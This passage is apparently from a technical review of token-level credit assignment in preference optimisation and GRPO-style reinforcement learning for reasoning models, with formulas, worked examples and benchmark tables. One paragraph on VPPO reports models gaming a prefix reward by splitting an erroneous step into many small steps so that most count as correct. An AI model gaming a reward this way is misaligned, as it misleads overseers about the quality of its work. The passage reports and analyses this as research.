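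For GAW-PO, a constant weight of 0.489 on every rejected token was enough to prevent the collapse. Using gradients raised the average score by 2.09 points, but more than half of that gain came from HumanEval+, where the score rose from 62.40 to 75.35. That benchmark may be unstable in this setting, because a variant of GAW-PO that also used gradients, but with two average directions instead of one, scored only 63.01 on it.

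Most of OTPO's gain, and probably much of GAW-PO's stability, therefore comes from changing the total weight of an output. The choice of tokens has a smaller effect, which was measured on different tasks for each method. OTPO's main tests used open-ended requests, where shared content may well be the relevant part, while GAW-PO's used mathematics, code and factual questions, where a rejected output often contains correct work worth protecting.

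TIS-DPO has the strongest evidence that the choice of tokens matters, since equal weights did no better than DPO. Its control with random weights is less informative. Liu and colleagues drew those weights from between −0.5 and 1.5. If they drew them uniformly, a quarter were negative, which rewarded tokens that the loss was meant to penalise and penalised tokens it was meant to reward. This could explain why random weights did so much worse than equal ones.

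### Comparing the outputs at every prefix

Another way to keep the suffix from dominating is to make many small comparisons instead of one. Write $m_t=\beta(\ell_t^+-\ell_t^-)$ for the contribution of position $t$ to the margin. DPO adds these up and then applies the log-sigmoid. Autoregressive DPO (2026) moves the sum outside:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t\log\sigma(m_t)$$

In the shared prefix every $m_t$ is zero, so those terms contribute no gradient. After the prefix, each position has its own factor, $\sigma(-m_t)$. Lowering the probabilities of the 50 suffix tokens therefore doesn't reduce the gradient on the divergent token, whose factor stays at 0.5 until its own log-ratios change. DPO's factor would have fallen to 0.007.

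The suffix tokens' factors also shrink more slowly. After a token's log-probability falls by 1, its factor is still 0.475, so the loss keeps pushing it down almost as hard as before. This weakens DPO's protection against lowering probabilities too far.

The loss also compares tokens at the same position in the two sequences. These tokens correspond in the worked pair, but in most pairs they no longer do once the wording differs. Abdin and colleagues object to comparing next-token probabilities in texts that have diverged, and their objection applies fully here.

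A loss can instead compare everything written so far. With $M_t=m_1+\dots+m_t$, it becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t\log\sigma(M_t)$$

Each token now takes part in every comparison from its own position to the end. In the worked pair, "112" is in eight comparisons, the comma in seven and "117" in one. At the start of training, the token weights therefore decay linearly from the divergence point, with no parameter to tune. If the 50 suffix tokens each fall by 1 in log-probability, the divergent token keeps about 28% of its original coefficient, compared with 1.3% under DPO.

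The judge's preference has to hold at each of these prefixes, which is a stronger requirement than POET's. If the preferred output begins with "Sure" and the rejected one with "Certainly", the loss treats "Sure" as better starting at the first token, which appears in more comparisons than any other.

TBPO (2026) also compares outputs at every prefix, and APAO (2026) does so for recommendation. Some recommender systems use beam search to generate a product's identifier one token at a time. As in parsing, they lose the right product once its prefix drops out of the beam. The label at each prefix is also more reliable than in a preference pair, because the data records which product the user chose and any departure from that product's identifier is an error.

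## Shared prefixes in reinforcement learning on groups of samples

A preference pair contains one good and one bad continuation of a shared opening, which are too few to judge how good the opening is. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually samples more outputs per question, so the same opening can lead to several right and several wrong answers.

A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024. The model writes a group of outputs for each question, often eight. A program gives output $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every token of that output then has the same score:

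$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, so it penalises every token in a wrong output. With four right and four wrong outputs, tokens in the right outputs score +1 and tokens in the wrong ones score −1.

### The total push on a shared prefix

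When several outputs begin with the same tokens, their scores for those tokens add up. Suppose all eight outputs for the worked question begin "17 × 6 =". Four continue with "102", but one of them then gets the sum wrong. The other four continue with "112", but one of them corrects itself and reaches 107.

| Output so far | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Total push on its last token |
|---|---|---|---|
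| 17 × 6 = | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 17 × 6 = 102 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| 17 × 6 = 112 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 17 × 6 = 112, and 112 + 5 = 117 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The scores in a group always add up to zero, so an opening that all eight outputs share gets no push, just as in a DPO pair. For a prefix $s$ that occurs in $k$ outputs, the total is

$$\sum_{i\,:\,y_i\text{ begins with }s}A_i=\frac{k\left(\hat V(s)-\bar r\right)}{\sigma}$$

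where $\hat V(s)$ is the share of those $k$ outputs that are right. This share is a rollout estimate of the prefix value, and $\bar r$ is the same estimate for the start of the output. GRPO never computes a prefix value, but where outputs overlap, its total push follows the estimated change in value since the start. For "112", the formula gives 4 × (0.25 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −2.

The correct sum "117" has a larger total than the mistake because the comparison is with the start, not the preceding token. The effect on raw scores, however, can be larger for the mistake. If the model gives "102" and "112" a probability of 0.5 each, the eight outputs together lower the raw score of "112" by 2 units. If it gives "117" a probability of 0.8 after "112 + 5 =", three penalties lower the raw score of "117" by only 0.6 units.

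### Why the estimate is rough

Four outputs give little evidence about a prefix. If the choice between "102" and "112" made no difference to success, a random half of this group would still contain at least three wrong outputs 24% of the time.

Long free-form outputs also rarely share enough text. Suppose that two outputs that have matched so far choose the same next token 95% of the time. The probability that they share their first 50 tokens is then 8%, and the probability that they share their first 100 is 0.6%. A group of eight contains 28 pairs of outputs, so on average about two pairs match for 50 tokens, but only about one group in six has a pair that matches for 100. Once an output diverges from all the others, each of its tokens carries that output's full score, and GRPO again penalises the whole output. Two outputs that do the same calculation in different words also don't offset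 each other in the loss.

Some versions of GRPO divide each output's contribution by its length, which changes the totals for shared tokens, as length normalisation does in SimPO. If the four right outputs have 100 tokens each and the four wrong ones have 200, each token of the common opening gets 4/100 − 4/200 = +0.02 instead of zero. For the prefix "17 × 6 = 112", the net penalty is zero if the three wrong outputs are each three times as long as the right one. Dividing the group's summed contributions by its total number of tokens avoids this.

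Clipping can also upset the balance when a program makes several updates on the same group. Once a shared token's probability has risen by more than a set limit, often 20%, the right outputs stop raising it but the wrong ones still lower it.

### Sparing the steps before the first error

One response is to find the error in each wrong output and change the scores before it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, call their version Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). A process reward model scores the steps of each wrong output, and the first step with a score below 0.8 counts as the first error. Each token then starts with the value

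$$a_{i,t}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if output } i\text{ is right}\\ \alpha&\text{if output } i\text{ is wrong and token } t\text{ is in its rewarded prefix}\\ 0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha$ at 0.5. VPPO averages these values within each output, takes the mean of the eight averages and subtracts it from every token's value. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For stronger models, a floor also raises any negative score in a rewarded prefix to zero.

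Take a group with four copies of the accepted output from the worked pair and four of the rejected one, and let the rewarded prefix be "17 × 6 =":

| Tokens | GRPO (not divided by σ) | VPPO | VPPO with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right output | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| Wrong output, before the error | −0.50 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Wrong output, from "112" on | −0.50 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Total for each token of "17 × 6 =" | 0 | +1.33 | +1.67 |

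VPPO decides where the blame begins but not where it ends, because "112" and "117" have the same score.

Liu and colleagues describe the opposing updates to a shared opening as a gradient conflict that VPPO removes. When the tokens match exactly, however, it is reasonable for the updates to sum to zero, since an opening common to all eight outputs has shown no advantage over any other. The case for VPPO is stronger for wrong outputs that share no text with a right one, because GRPO penalises their sound steps and nothing offsets the penalty.

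VPPO can also learn from a question that the model always gets wrong. If all eight outputs were the rejected one, every GRPO score would be zero, but VPPO would give "17 × 6 =" a score of +0.33 and the rest −0.17.

Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong outputs from training and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, 34% of the steps came before it. They also drew 32 outputs for each of the 30 questions in AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and then 32 continuations from each correct prefix. Eight questions had a right answer only among the continuations, and one had a right answer only among the original outputs. But a question with 32 failures can have up to 32 prefixes and over a thousand continuations, so the extra attempts may explain part of this result.

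On 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers, the error detector, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, found the exact step containing the error in 63.2% of cases, stopped too early in 25.0%, stopped too late in 7.3% and found no error in 4.5%. Stopping too early penalises some sound steps, but GRPO would have penalised them anyway. Stopping too late is worse because it rewards the mistake.

### A loophole and the results

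Rewarding everything before the first error encouraged the model to write more steps. It could split one large step that contained an error into many small ones, most of which then counted as correct. In one algebra problem, a model trained this way used 26 steps where another used four. VPPO therefore leaves the last part of the good prefix unrewarded, usually as many tokens as the prompt contains. This raised the average score of the smallest model from 34.4 to 35.4. However, the correct tokens just before the error now get the same negative score as the error itself.

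The experiments used eight mathematics benchmarks and 16 answers per question. Two baselines, Mixed and RTS, also use judgements of individual steps but turn them into one score for the whole output. Mixed averages the step scores and combines them with the final reward, while RTS uses the share of steps before the first error.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, not divided by σ | Mixed | RTS | VPPO |
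|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 34.0 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 37.1 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

VPPO led by 1.0 to 1.5 points in the fairest comparison, which is with GRPO that also omits the division by $\sigma$. For the 8B model, about three quarters of that lead came from one contest, the February 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament (12.9 against 6.7). VPPO was sensitive to its settings. When it divided by $\sigma$, it fell below GRPO on the 8B model, and raising $\alpha$ to 0.9 cut the smallest model's average to 33.0. Liu and colleagues used the floor only for the non-thinking model, because it helped that model but hurt the two base models.

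RTS is a weak test of partial credit for whole outputs because, with the settings that Liu and colleagues obtained from its developers, even a wrong solution with nearly every step right earns a reward of less than 0.00005. RTS hardly differs from GRPO unless all eight outputs are wrong, in which case dividing by a tiny $\sigma$ magnifies the small differences between their rewards.

Unlike Self-Explore, VPPO did not narrow the range of solutions. With 128 attempts per AIME question, the 8B model solved 59.9% of questions after VPPO and 53.3% after GRPO. The non-thinking model gained less, solving 70.6% after VPPO and 68.1% after GRPO, and with eight and 16 attempts it did slightly worse after VPPO than after GRPO.

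Liu and colleagues also prove that training with VPPO can take far fewer samples than training with a final-answer reward. On a tree of $H$ two-way choices with a single right path, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with $H$ under the final-answer reward, but roughly in proportion to $H$ under VPPO. The proof assumes a perfect error detector, and real problems usually have more than one right path.

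### Sampling new continuations from one prefix

Another response is to make the outputs share a prefix. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, return to a point inside a failed output and sample again from there. The prompt makes the model write one reasoning step at a time, so each return point falls between two steps. For each question, the procedure is:

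1. Sample complete outputs until one fails. Set the failure aside and collect four other complete outputs as an ordinary GRPO group.
2. Choose a step in the failed output and keep only the text before it.
3. Sample four continuations from that prefix.
4. Score each continuation relative to the other three, and mask the prefix in the loss.

Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks the reset step at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) gives the model its failed output and prompts it for the number of the first wrong step.

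In the worked example, SRPO would ideally return to "17 × 6 =" and sample four continuations. If two write "102" and succeed while two write "112" and fail, the totals at the divergence point are +2 for "102" and −2 for "112". The loss doesn't include the original failed output, so training penalises "112" only if the model writes it again. SRPO doesn't truncate the suffix, so it still penalises "117" in each continuation that fails.

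The loss for the four continuations is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{A_i}{T_i}\,\log\pi_\theta(c_i\mid x')$$

where $x'$ is the question followed by the kept prefix, $c_i$ is continuation $i$ and $T_i$ is its length in tokens. As in SimPO, dividing by length would otherwise leave a small push on the prefix, which the mask removes. Because $T_i$ leaves out the prefix, each remaining token also counts for more. After a prefix of 600 tokens, each token of a 200-token continuation has four times the weight it would have if the loss divided by the full length.

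Samanta and colleagues measured this on a coding task. On questions where both groups provided a training signal, the signal per token was stronger in the continuations than in the complete outputs at 10 of 11 training steps, typically by about 21%.

### Does the choice of prefix matter?

RRPO and SRPO differ only in where they return to, so comparing them is a good test of whether locating the error helps. Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 400 olympiad problems, with three runs per method and about eight outputs per question. The baselines included GRPO, two methods that train on a second attempt (SCoRe and Critique-GRPO), and SPO-Tree, which resamples from points chosen by simple rules. SRPO scored best on seven of ten benchmarks for Qwen and six of ten for OLMo. RRPO did about as well as GRPO, so resampling and masking were not enough without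 a well-chosen prefix.

SRPO's largest gains came outside the subject of its training data, which casts some doubt on credit assignment as the explanation. Qwen scored 26.0 before training and 25.5 after SRPO on held-out olympiad problems, the subject it was trained on. On physics questions it rose from 26.6 to 45.5, with a standard deviation of 11.8 between runs, while GRPO reached 26.9. Better credit assignment should help most on problems like those in training, so these gains may partly reflect a change in how the model answers.

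On coding problems from LiveCodeBench, SRPO reached a higher pass rate than GRPO and RRPO, and it reached their pass rates two to three times as fast. Training and testing used the same 383 problems with different unit tests, so this experiment doesn't show whether the gains extend to new problems. SRPO's training also took about 1.5 times as long as GRPO's, because the model has to locate the error before it can generate the new continuations. If the speed-up counts training steps, SRPO is about 1.3 to 2 times as fast as GRPO in elapsed time.

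Samanta and colleagues then compared the prefixes SRPO chose in the coding experiment with the error locations that Claude Opus 4.5 gave. About half of the prefixes ended before the error and half already contained it. At least one of the four continuations succeeded for 28.7% of the clean prefixes and 16.3% of the faulty ones. The model learned nothing from many resets because all four continuations had the same result. This happened in 65% to 88% of the groups, depending on the training step, compared with 31% to 66% for the complete outputs.

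In theory, training could gain most from a perfect locator, which always finds points in an output where a better next step would clearly help. If a randomly chosen point has probability $p$ of being one of these, sampling only from them cuts the number of samples by a factor of $1/p^2$ and increases the guaranteed improvement per update by a factor of $1/p$. With $p$ at 0.1, that means 100 times fewer samples and 10 times the guaranteed improvement. The gains would be smaller with a locator that is right half the time.

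Replacing SRPO's group of four complete outputs with more continuations, either from the same prefix or from a second one, lowered scores on most benchmarks for both models. As in Hierarchical Preference Learning, the local comparison worked best when added to whole-output training.

### Locating divergence in hidden states

Right and wrong outputs may follow the same reasoning in different words. Comparing their hidden states, the vectors the network computes at each token, might show where the reasoning diverges even when the text never matches. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind called SHEAR. It divides each output into overlapping spans of tokens and treats the hidden states in each span as a cloud of points. In the paper's analysis, spans are 100 tokens long and start every 25 tokens.

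The distance between two spans is the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest average cost of moving one cloud onto the other. For each span in a wrong output, SHEAR finds the nearest span in any right output, and vice versa. A large distance means that nothing in the opposing outputs resembles the span. The token's weight and new score are

$$w_t=\frac{1}{\bar n}\max_{k\,:\,t\in S_k}d_k,\qquad \tilde A_{i,t}=w_t\,A_i$$

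where $S_k$ is a span that contains the token, $d_k$ is its distance and $\bar n$ is the average length of the hidden-state vectors in the group.

Chen and colleagues tested whether distance tracks reasoning quality by sampling 16 continuations from each of many points in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions. Averaged by position, the chance of success fell as the distance rose, with a rank correlation of −0.96, but any two quantities that change steadily along an output would give a similar figure. Changes within single outputs are better evidence of a local link. At points where the estimated chance of success changed, that change had a correlation of −0.42 with the change in distance.

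The resulting weights may not differ much. The average distance was about 0.67 in the first quarter of the positions and 0.75 in the last. If the training weights follow the same pattern, late tokens get only about 12% more weight than early ones. The weights also locate the divergence imprecisely, because each token takes the largest weight of any span that contains it. With spans of 100 tokens, a high weight can extend up to 99 tokens back into the shared reasoning. The distance tends to stay high after the divergence, so SHEAR is a mild version of penalising every token from the divergence on.

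Chen and colleagues prove that spans after a divergence have larger expected distances than spans before it if the true difference is more than twice a noise term. The noise term shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 100 tokens and several thousand dimensions, this factor is still above 0.99, so the proof offers little reassurance unless the hidden states effectively occupy far fewer dimensions.

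The average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, over three runs, were:

| Model | GRPO | Weights from token uncertainty | Weights from a process reward model | SHEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.7 | 25.1 | 25.1 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Base | 45.4 | 46.3 | 41.2 | 46.9 |

These scores all come from each method's best checkpoint on the test benchmarks themselves, so they are probably too high. Gains on code were smaller, at 0.6 to 1.1 points. The process reward model hurt results on the 14B model, as step scores did in the Mixed baseline. VPPO had more success with the same process reward model, but used it only to find the first error. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that the location of the first error is more reliable than the scores themselves.

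Two other measures of distance between clouds worked almost as well as Wasserstein distance. Comparing only the directions of the spans' average vectors scored slightly below GRPO, at 48.4 against 48.8. Hidden states therefore seem to contain a useful signal that depends on more than the average direction.

### Weighting spans by their effect on the answer

Another way to assign blame is to ask which parts of an output determined its answer. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, replace one span at a time with padding tokens and measure how much less probable the output's final answer becomes:

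$$I(s_k)=\log P_\theta(a\mid x,r)-\log P_\theta(a\mid x,r_{-s_k})$$

Here $a$ is the final answer, $r$ the reasoning before it and $r_{-s_k}$ the same reasoning with span $s_k$ blanked out. A program finds up to ten spans per output, mainly calculations and sentences. It rescales their importance to weights ranging from 0.5 for the least important span to 4 for the most important. These weights multiply the token scores in DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

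Three small models trained on GSM8K gave these accuracies, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Equal weights | By importance | Random weights | Reversed importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.2 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The gains over equal weights were small, and only the one for Qwen2.5-3B was statistically significant at the end of training. The controls give stronger evidence that it matters which spans get more weight. Random weights brought no consistent gain, and reversing the weights gave the lowest score for all three models. Weighting made each training step take 32% to 74% longer, but the weighted models reached the baseline's final accuracy in fewer than half as many steps.

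The measurement may be crude. About 87% of the spans reduced the answer's log-probability by more than 50, which is implausibly large for an answer of a few digits. Long runs of padding may disturb the model regardless of what the missing text contained.

The most important step in a rejected output is also not necessarily the one with the mistake. Suppose the output ends "17 × 6 = 112, and 112 + 5 = 117. The answer is 117." Blanking out "17 × 6 = 112" leaves the second calculation intact, so 117 is still the likely answer. Blanking out "112 + 5 = 117" removes the text the model would copy the answer from. Khandoga and colleagues' method would therefore penalise the correct addition more than the incorrect multiplication. The same weighting does less harm in a correct output, because every calculation that leads to the answer deserves some credit.
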